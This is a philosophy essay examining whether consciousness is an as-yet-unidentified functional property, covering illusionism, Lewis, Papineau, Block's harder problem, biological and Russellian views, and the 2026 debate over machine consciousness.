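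Illusionists have yet to explain how introspection can represent qualities that nothing has. Katalin Balog argues that people can understand what "phenomenal" means only because they are acquainted with real phenomenal properties. Jesse Prinz objects that beliefs are too coarse to account for the richness of experience. Frankish replies that introspection may draw on detailed sensory representations as well as beliefs. He suggests that a person might think of a feel as "the phenomenal property with *this* kind of content", much as someone at a séance might talk about "that kind of ectoplasm". He concedes that this account is only a sketch. Illusionists have shown that their view is coherent, but until they explain how such representations get their content, they have not shown that it accounts for how vivid experience seems.

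### Why people say that they have qualia

In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) turns the dispute towards a question both sides can investigate, the "meta-problem" of why people think there is a hard problem of consciousness. Saying and believing things are functions of the brain, so scientists can hope to explain them as they explain other behaviour. The explanation should be "topic-neutral", meaning it describes what the brain does without mentioning experience. *No Problem* (2019) questions how many people outside philosophy think there is a problem, but even a belief confined to philosophers needs explaining.

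Michael Graziano's attention schema theory, which Frankish also discusses, suggests a possible answer. In this theory, the brain selects some information for deeper processing and keeps a simplified model of this attention to help control it. The model leaves out the neurons and represents attention as a private mental grasp. A robot that relied on a similar model would report that its grasp of an apple had no describable physical properties. Graziano prefers to call consciousness a caricature rather than an illusion because the model represents something real.

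### The coincidence argument

If someone can explain why people believe in UFOs without mentioning any UFOs, the belief is poor evidence that UFOs exist. Frankish takes an argument of this form about consciousness from Chalmers, who set it out in 1996 without endorsing it:

1. Processes in the brain fully explain why people judge that they have qualia.
2. Qualia play no part in those processes.
3. If qualia play no part in producing the judgements, it would be a coincidence if the judgements were true.
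4. Nobody should rely on such a coincidence.
5. Therefore, people's judgements that they have qualia are no reason to believe in qualia.

If the argument succeeds, it removes the usual reason for believing in qualia, but it does not prove that there are none. Frankish thinks the simplest conclusion is then that they do not exist.

Physicalists who believe in qualia can reject the second premise. If an experience's painful feel is a brain state, and that state causes the person to say "It hurts", then the feel helps to produce the judgement and there is no coincidence. A topic-neutral explanation includes the feel but describes it in other terms. Papineau argues in *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'* that Chalmers overlooks how naturally ordinary physicalism deals with the problem. Frankish can still ask why the brain state counts as a feel rather than as a cause of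 false judgements about feels, but that is his earlier challenge about diet qualia, and the coincidence argument adds nothing to it.

Russellian monists can also reject the second premise. If phenomenal properties belong to the intrinsic nature of matter, they take part in every physical process, including the ones that lead people to talk about qualia. But if the intrinsic nature of matter were different and its structure were the same, people would presumably say the same things about their experiences. Russellian monists therefore still have to explain why what people say is true.

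Dualists who accept the first two premises have to reject the third or the fourth. They can say, as Chalmers does, that a law of nature connects experience with functional organisation. Whenever a brain produces the judgement, the law ensures a matching experience, so the match is not an accident within our world. But a different law might have paired the same judgement with no experience. Pautz (2020), in *Consciousness and Coincidence*, discusses Chalmers's own worry that the connection between consciousness and behaviour looks "lucky".

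Dualists could instead say that people know their experiences simply by having them, a reply they can also give to Jackson's later argument. But this acquaintance would not be what leads anyone to say that they have qualia, so dualists could not cite anyone's statements, including their own, as evidence that they have it.

The coincidence argument is therefore strong against the view that qualia have no effects, which Jackson held in 1982 and later gave up. It has little force against functionalists, who think that experiences help cause people to talk about them.

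### The function that illusionists are looking for

In 2019, Frankish asked whether anything would be left to explain if scientists could explain all of people's intuitions about experience in topic-neutral terms. In the passage that Closer to Truth quotes, he writes that realists say yes and illusionists say no. But a realist who is a functionalist might also say no, because the full explanation would already have described experience.

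Strong illusionists take "qualia" to mean something that nothing has. They still have to find the functional property that makes people judge that they have qualia, but on their view the word does not refer to that property. A functionalist who believes in qualia might study the mechanisms behind the same judgments and conclude that "qualia" has referred to those mechanisms all along.

Tye and the illusionists may also look for different processes. On Tye's theory, sensory information that is ready to influence beliefs is enough for experience, whether or not the creature can introspect. Illusionists have to explain a judgement about experience, so they also need to find the processes that represent sensory states to the person who has them. Nicole Marinsek and Michael Gazzaniga, whose work Frankish discusses, point out that both hemispheres of split-brain patients show signs of consciousness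 after the surgery. If the appearance of phenomenal consciousness comes from introspection, each hemisphere should be able to introspect separately and come under the illusion. They tentatively conclude from the experimental evidence that each can.

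## Whether the words name a functional property not yet identified

A functionalist who believes in qualia can say that "experience" refers to a functional property even though nobody yet knows which one, just as "water" referred to H2O long before chemists discovered what water is. Philosophers have described two ways a word can refer to something of unknown nature, and each suggests a different view of experience.

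### Naming something before knowing what it is

A speaker can name an unknown thing by describing what it does. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, imagines a detective who tells the guests at a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, and describes what each did. The guests can now talk about X without knowing who X is. If Plum turns out to have done what the detective says X did, then X was Plum. Lewis thinks everyday beliefs about the mind form a theory of the same kind, in which a word such as "pain" names whatever state has the causes and effects these beliefs describe.

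Someone can also name an unknown thing by pointing to samples, such as the stuff that fills rivers and falls as rain:

x is water ⇔ x is the same kind of stuff as these samples

The speaker may not know what kind of stuff the samples are. Prospectors who called iron pyrite "gold" were wrong even if they could not tell the two apart, because pyrite is not the same kind of stuff as the samples. Schwitzgebel also uses samples to define phenomenal consciousness. He lists experiences and asks what they obviously share.

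Discovering what kind the samples belong to takes more than finding something that is always present in them. Block (2002), in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, explains that people accept that water is H2O because this identification explains many facts at once. For example, H2O molecules take up more room when they bond into a lattice than they do in the liquid. If water is H2O and freezing is the formation of this lattice, then ice is less dense than water and floats. By the same standard, a functional property would be a good candidate for experience if it explained why red looks more like orange than like green, why anaesthetics remove experience, and why people find experience so hard to describe.

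### Lewis's madman and Martian

Lewis tested his approach on two imaginary people. The madman feels pain as others do, but his pain comes from moderate exercise on an empty stomach. The pain makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers, and he has no wish to be rid of it. The Martian has a hydraulic mind with no neurons. When someone pinches him, small cavities in his feet fill with fluid, and this makes him groan and try to stop the pinching. Lewis thought both were possible and both were in pain.

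The two cases pull a theory in opposite directions. If pain is the causal role, the madman is not in pain, because nothing in him plays that role. If pain is the firing of C-fibres, the Martian is not in pain, because he has no C-fibres. Lewis's solution brings in other members of the population:

x is in pain ⇔ x is in the state that plays pain's role in x's population

The madman's brain is in the state that plays the role of pain in most humans, and the Martian's cavities are in the state that plays it in most Martians. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis* describes the theory as reconciling the motives behind functionalism with those behind the identity theory, which holds that mental states are brain states. The role determines what "pain" refers to, and in humans it refers to a state of the brain.

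Lewis needed a way to choose the right population. Ideally, it should include human beings, since "pain" is their word, include the person in question without that person being exceptional in it, and be a natural kind such as a species. Schwitzgebel, in *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011), observes that the Martian's population fails only the condition of including human beings, and that the madman is exceptional in his own population.

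Lewis's account has the strange result that a man's pain could end without any change inside him. Suppose he is in a state that plays the role of pain in most people but the role of hunger in him and a few others. On Lewis's account, he is in pain. If everyone in whom it plays the role of pain died, the state would play the role of hunger in everyone left, so his pain would end. Lewis could count the dead as members of the population, but the man's pain would still depend on other people.

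Lewis also could not say that only the label "pain" depends on other people, while the feeling depends on the man himself, because he insists that pain is a feeling and that a theory of what makes a state pain is also a theory of how that state feels. This directly answers the complaint that functionalists leave out what pain is like, but it makes the genocide example more damaging. A functionalist can avoid the problem by denying that the madman is in pain and saying that pain is the role itself.

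### Whether samples pick out the role or the realiser

Pointing to samples seems to avoid these difficulties, because it does not require describing pain's role. Researchers could collect people's reports and look for a property present whenever people say they are in pain and absent whenever they say they are not. Papineau, in *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, agrees that this method can rule out many candidates. Brain activity found only in stabbing pains is too narrow, because people report other pains without it. Activity common to pain and sensations of heat is too broad, because people who feel only warmth deny being in pain.

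But at least two candidates would remain. One is a physical property, such as a certain type of activity in carbon-based neurons. The other is the causal organisation that this activity produces, which other materials might also produce. The two always occur together in humans, so no amount of data about humans can separate them. The second candidate also covers more than one possibility, since one can describe the organisation of neurons or, more abstractly, the computation they carry out.

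If researchers pricked a silicon duplicate of a human with a pin and asked whether it hurt, it would say yes, because it has the same organisation as a human. It would say this whether or not it felt anything, so its answer is evidence of pain only for someone who already believes that the organisation is enough.

Papineau points out that the same problem could arise among humans. Suppose men's and women's brains carried out the same computations about pain with different arrangements of neurons. Women could trust one another's reports because they would share every relevant property. But they could take men's reports at face value only after deciding that what matters is the computation rather than the arrangement of neurons.

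General arguments about causation might settle the matter instead. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim has argued that only strictly physical states have real causal power, which would favour the realiser. Stephen Yablo's example of a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red, and pecks at a scarlet triangle, favours the role. It seems better to say that the pigeon pecked because the triangle was red than because it was scarlet, since any other red would have had the same effect. Similarly, if any realiser of pain's role would have made someone pull their hand away, the role seems the better explanation of the movement. This is a good reason to explain behaviour by roles, but it shows that pain is the role only if pain is whatever best explains the behaviour, which opponents of functionalism doubt.

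### Papineau's answer: the words are too vague

Papineau concludes that there is no fact about whether the silicon duplicate is in pain. In a comparison he borrows from Block, speakers of an Eskimo language had a word for whale oil, and traders later introduced a petroleum product that looked and worked the same. The word applied to the new product if it meant anything with that appearance and use, but not if it meant a substance with a certain chemical or biological origin. The speakers' earlier usage did not settle which it meant, because the question had never come up.

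Papineau thinks "pain" is vague in the same way. People gain phenomenal concepts by having experiences, and use them to keep track of human experiences. The same human beings have the physical property and the causal organisation, so nothing makes the concept refer to one rather than the other. He says the concept of being conscious at all is vague for the same reason.

Papineau holds that the duplicate's own state is definite, but that it is indefinite whether this state is similar enough to human experience for the human word "conscious" to apply. Most people will object that either there is something it is like to be the duplicate or there is not. Cats, fish, slugs, plants and stones all exist in their own ways, and Papineau sees no reason to expect the phrase "something it is like" to draw a sharp line among them. He thinks people expect one because they unreflectively treat experience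 as an extra property, distinct from both the physical activity and its organisation.

This argument is hard for a materialist to resist. If someone knows everything about the duplicate's materials and organisation but still asks whether it really feels pain, the question seems to be about a third property. A materialist who disagrees with Papineau has to say what makes "pain" refer to the role or to the realiser. The answer might be that one candidate explains much more about human experience than the other, as H2O explains more about water than wetness does. But a person who finds it incredible that their own consciousness could be a matter of similarity to a human standard has a reason to doubt materialism, and Papineau's explanation of why people find this incredible does not show that they are wrong.

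### Block's harder problem

Block holds that there may be a fact about beings unlike us that people have no idea how to discover. He calls this the "harder problem" of consciousness, and illustrates it with Commander Data, an android from *Star Trek*. In Block's version, Data is a superficial duplicate of a human being. He shares the causal relations that common sense recognises, so the state that plays the role of pain makes him moan, but he need not follow laws that only psychologists have discovered. His control system has nothing in common with a human brain that it doesn't also share with a toaster. The problem arises in four steps:

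1. There is no reason to think that such a being is impossible.
2. Data's similarity to human beings is a reason to think that he is conscious, but further discoveries could cancel it.
3. His different physical make-up is not enough to justify believing that he is not conscious.
4. Nobody has any conception of evidence that would justify believing either that he is conscious or that he is not.

To support the second step, Block imagines finding that the state playing the role of pain in an android is the kind of state that regulates the pituitary gland in humans. People never experience that process. The discovery would weaken the case for thinking the android feels pain, even though it would still be just as functionally similar to people.

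Block argues that even if Data behaves the same as a human, and experience causes the human's behaviour, it doesn't follow that experience causes Data's. He compares two computers that carry out the same computations, one using electricity and the other using fluid in pipes. The fluid causes the second computer's output, but this is no reason to infer that there is fluid in the first.

If consciousness has a scientific nature, as Block assumes by default, then any experience Data shares with people should have a scientific basis that they also share. Kim suggests that human thought and robot thought might be separate subjects that merely share a name. Block rejects this for experience because, if Data and a human being both feel pain, they have something real in common. One could define a property they share, such as having either a human brain state or Data's silicon state, but Block thinks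 nobody could have a good reason to identify pain with it.

The argument depends most on its fourth step, and Block admits that he has no real argument for that step. He hopes readers will find it obvious once they understand the case. A functionalist who defines experience by common-sense roles will reject the second step, because on that view Data is conscious by definition. Functionalists who expect science to find the relevant role cannot answer so easily, because they too have to start from human beings, and Data may lack whatever role they discover. The problem is therefore as serious for the view that experience is an unidentified function as for the biological view Block prefers.

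### Four proposed functions

Knowing which function goes with experience in human beings would be a large advance, even if nobody could apply the result to Data. Four influential candidates are broadcasting information through a global workspace, monitoring one's own mental states, Lamme's recurrent processing in the sensory areas, and Graziano's attention schema.

Sperling's letter experiment helps to separate them. People could not predict which of the three rows the tone would ask for, so their average of 3.3 letters from that row suggests that they had retained about as much of each of the others:

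3.3 × 3 = 9.9 letters out of 12

This is about five more than they could report without the tone, so some letters were briefly available but gone before people could name them. When the tone came a second late, this advantage almost disappeared. Participants commonly said that they had seen the whole grid. Block accepts these reports and concludes that people experience more than they can access.

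| Proposed function | What people would experience before the tone |
|---|---|
| Broadcasting information through the workspace | Four or five particular letters, and a general impression of a full grid |
| Having information ready to enter the workspace | About ten particular letters |
| Monitoring one's own mental states | As much detail as the person represents themselves as seeing |
| Recurrent processing in visual areas | Most or all of the letters |
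| Modelling one's own attention | No particular number; the model explains why people are sure they saw the whole grid |

A defender of broadcasting can say that people experience the unreported letters only as letters, without any definite shapes. On this account, the brain keeps an unconscious trace of the shapes, and the tone makes the trace of one row conscious. Block's supporters reply that the grid did not look like a blur of indefinite letters. But participants' descriptions of the letters they failed to name depend on their memory of the grid, and asking about those letters while they are still available would change what participants attend to. The experiment shows that the brain holds more than people can report, but not whether people experience the rest.

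The result matters less if access consciousness requires only that information be ready for use. Every row was ready until the tone sounded, so a functionalist can agree with Block that people experienced about ten letters and still identify experience with readiness. But readiness seems insufficient for experience. Much of the information in memory, such as the name of one's first school, is also ready for use, and nobody experiences it until it comes to mind. The functionalist would have to explain how the letters differ, perhaps in their format or their place in the visual system.

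Each of the other proposals has its own difficulty. A higher-order state might represent someone as seeing red when they have no such visual state. If the person would still experience red, the higher-order state is enough without a visual state to monitor, and if they would not, monitoring is not enough. Recurrent processing explains why the whole grid might be conscious, but it is unclear whether such processing counts as a function in the relevant sense. The term describes how signals travel, and the unfolding argument shows that a network without feedback could produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Graziano's theory explains people's claims to be conscious better than it explains sensory detail. An engineer could also give a very simple robot a model of its own attention, and many people would hesitate to call the robot conscious.

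None of these difficulties is fatal, and a combination of the four functions might do better than any one of them. But in a healthy human brain they normally occur together. Researchers can separate them only in unusual conditions, such as brief displays and brain damage, where it is hardest to know whether to trust people's reports.

### Biological accounts

Biological naturalists doubt that any computation, including one not yet identified, would be enough for consciousness. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* defines their view as the claim that consciousness requires an organic, living substrate. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, its best-known current defender, argues in *The illusion of conscious AI* that the brain is much less like a computer than people assume. A program can be moved from one computer to another, but the brain has no clean division between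 "mindware" and "wetware", and even a single neuron is a complicated biological factory. Seth suggests that consciousness may come from being alive rather than from processing information.

Block has recently defended a related view, summarised in the blog post *Does consciousness require biology?*. Something has to fill the causal roles in a computation, and in the brain these realisers are biological. Block thinks the realisers, which lie below the level of computation, may be necessary for consciousness. He accepts that some of them may turn out to be computational too, but argues that there is eventually a lower level that is not.

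Whether these views are alternatives to functionalism depends on why biology matters. Living things repair themselves, regulate their temperature and take in energy to stay intact. If consciousness depends on these activities, it depends on what the organism does, and the unidentified property could be functional in a broad sense. An artificial system that really maintained itself in the same way would then be a candidate for consciousness. Chandaria and colleagues place organisms' self-regulation on a scale of functional descriptions, below computation and causal structure, and treat claims about particular materials separately.

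The alternative is that the material itself matters. Campero and colleagues consider the claim that a perfect silicon duplicate would lack consciousness because of the intrinsic nature of carbon. Such a duplicate is hard to imagine, since in oxygen-rich air it would breathe out silicon dioxide, a solid. They think supporters of biological views are more likely to say that carbon is a better building material, because it forms stronger bonds and its oxides are gases. Consciousness would then require living tissue in practice, but carbon would not be part of what experience is.

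Every creature that people confidently regard as conscious is alive, which gives biological accounts some support. But every such creature also processes information, and there is no case of one without the other in which anyone knows whether experience was present. The observation that brains are unlike computers is more useful, because it shows that a functional duplicate of a brain might have to copy much more than the firing of neurons, though it doesn't show that a complete copy would lack experience.

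### Intrinsic natures and the two sides of information

Other philosophers, called Russellian monists, look for the missing property in the nature of matter in general. Physics describes an electron's mass by how the electron resists acceleration, and its charge by how it attracts and repels other particles. Russellian monists argue that this describes only what an electron does, and that whatever has these dispositions presumably has some nature of its own. They suggest that experience consists of, or arises from, this intrinsic nature. On the version called panpsychism, the intrinsic natures of basic particles are very simple experiences. On another version, they are not experiences but produce experience when combined in the right way.

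Russellian monists identify experience with whatever ultimately plays the roles that physics describes. Mørch (2023), in *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness*, counts panpsychism, dualism and idealism among the views of a significant minority who think it may be impossible to explain experience fully in physical terms. Russellian monism has a clear advantage over dualism because it does not require experience to interfere with physical causes from outside. Its main difficulty is the "combination problem", which is that nobody has explained how billions of tiny experiences, or ingredients of experience, could add up to one person's view of a sunset. Until someone does, Russellian monists can place experience in nature but cannot explain why brains have it and sunsets do not.

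Chalmers proposed in 1995 that information has two basic aspects, one physical and one experiential. Information here means differences that can affect what happens next. The colours a person can experience form a three-dimensional space, and the brain's colour-processing states form a space with the same structure. Chalmers suggested that both contain the same information, with the brain states as its physical aspect and the colour experiences as its experiential aspect. This would explain why experience has the same structure as the information the brain can use.

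The proposal makes experience correspond to a functional structure without making it a functional property, but it also raises the question of how much information is enough. *The Conscious Mind* (Chalmers, 1996) discusses a thermostat with only three informational states, which lead to heating, cooling and no action. If all information has an experiential side, the thermostat has three extremely simple experiences. Chalmers took this possibility seriously but regarded the whole proposal as speculative. Avoiding the conclusion would require saying which information has an experiential side. The natural way to do that is to specify how a system uses the information, which would restart the search for the right function.

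### The dispute of 2026

These disagreements became practical when researchers asked whether artificial intelligence could be conscious, since a computer might have the right function without the biology. In *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, published in *Nature* in October 2026, Seth, Block and Tononi argued that silicon-based AI is unlikely to become conscious however intelligent it is, and recommended that researchers assume by default that it is not conscious. According to Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, their argument relies on the difference between intelligence and consciousness, challenges to computational functionalism, and theories that consciousness depends on its substrate.

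Seth, Block and Tononi all reject computational functionalism, though their theories are very different. Seth connects consciousness with life, Block with the biological realisers of computation, and Tononi with integrated information. Their agreement makes this rejection less dependent on any one theory, but they can't all be right about what consciousness is, and their theories exclude different machines. Tononi, for example, accepts that a silicon system with the right causal structure would be conscious. Rejecting computational functionalism also leaves open the possibility of a functional property at a lower level.

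Steve Fleming, a neuroscientist who studies how people monitor their own minds, published a reply on 1 December. He objects that Seth and colleagues define intelligence so broadly, as performing functions, that it covers anything cognitive science can measure. A machine's abilities would then count only as more intelligence, however closely they resembled those that accompany human consciousness. He argues that this settles the question of machine consciousness by definition instead of by experiment. Scientists have made progress with human consciousness by comparing conscious and unconscious processing, and these comparisons point to functions such as global availability, agency and the monitoring of one's own mind.

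Fleming's objection succeeds against the first of the three lines of argument, the only one he sets out to criticise. But all the comparisons he cites are from humans, in whom function and biology occur together. As Papineau's argument shows, such comparisons can show which functions accompany experience in people, but not whether those functions would be enough for experience in a machine. Fleming and Nicholas Shea have partly answered this by arguing that planning and imagination might also depend on unappreciated biological details, so it is arbitrary to suspect this only of consciousness. Fleming adds that if scientists found such a detail, engineers might be able to reproduce what it does.

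He also compares consciousness with life. In the nineteenth century, many people thought a vital spark distinguished living things from everything else. Biologists then explained heredity, metabolism and growth without one, although the word "life" remained useful. If consciousness is similar, the word is now partly a placeholder for things people do not yet understand about themselves, and it may eventually refer to a complicated set of functions. Chalmers replies, as he does about genes, that biologists only ever had to explain what living things do. The comparison therefore describes what success would look like for functionalists, but it is not evidence that they will succeed.

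In *Agnosticism about Artificial Consciousness*, the philosopher Tom McClelland argues that biological and functional theorists both go beyond the evidence when they judge whether machines are conscious. He says that scientists have learned what they know about consciousness by studying conscious organisms, which supports cautious conclusions about other animals but no firm verdict on machines. His position is close to Block's fourth step, and it seems right as an account of the present evidence.

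Chandaria and colleagues estimate the probability that a system has the capacity for consciousness by combining evidence about the system with degrees of confidence in different theories. Their illustrative estimates for current language models range from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8. They warn against treating this as a measured range, since it mainly reflects which level of description someone believes to be critical and how they read the evidence. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel assumes that disputes of this kind are about machines and not just about how to apply a word. Papineau would say that no experiment could settle some of these disputes, because they are about how to apply a word.

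### What philosophers believe

Functionalism is the most popular theory of consciousness among philosophers, but most do not hold it. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which had 1,785 respondents, 33% of those who answered accepted or leaned towards functionalism, 22% dualism, 13% the identity theory, 8% panpsychism and 5% eliminativism, the view that there is no such thing as consciousness (PhilPeople, *Survey Results*). Respondents could choose more than one answer. On another question, 62% said that there is a hard problem of consciousness and 30% that there is not.

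These figures do not show how many philosophers believe in an unidentified function, because functionalists were not asked whether they thought the relevant function was already known. They were also not asked whether they meant a computation, a causal structure or the regulation of a living body. Some people who chose the identity theory may agree with Lewis, who thought that a functional role determines which brain state is pain.

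### Whether there is one thing to find

All these proposals assume that the samples of experience have something in common. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, doubts that people mean the same thing by "consciousness". In *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term*, he describes roughly thirty conversations he had between 2008 and 2018, mostly with academics. He asked people who said they were conscious how they could tell, then pressed them for one to three hours to describe what they found in themselves. He remembers 17 different answers. About three people described introspection, and about three described a sense of purpose. Others mentioned the coherence of their experience, pleasure and pain, being awake, or feeling where their limbs are. One person described the sense of balance. More than 80% seemed surprised when he told them what others had said.

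Critch admits that he took few notes and reported the answers from memory. His method also encouraged disagreement, because when someone answered "awareness" or "experience", he asked them to describe a structure instead, in enough detail to check for it in another mind. Before anyone knew chemistry, people asked to explain the structure of water without calling it wet or clear might also have given many answers while still talking about the same substance. Some of the differences are therefore probably differences of theory. But others are hard to explain this way, since being awake and having a purpose in life are not two theories of one thing.

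People who point to the same samples may still be pointing to more than one kind of thing. The word "jade", used for a hard green stone, long seemed to name a single mineral. In 1863, the chemist Alexis Damour showed that some samples were jadeite and others nephrite, which have different compositions. Every piece of jade has a definite nature, but the pieces don't all share one.

Different aspects of experience may have different explanations. The awfulness of pain may consist largely in what pain does, as Lycan suggests, but it is much harder to say what the redness of red does that another colour could not. The experience of space might depend instead on the connections between neighbouring parts of the visual cortex. If so, functionalists could be right about awfulness and wrong about redness, and a search for the one function that makes a state conscious would fail even though each experience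 had an explanation.
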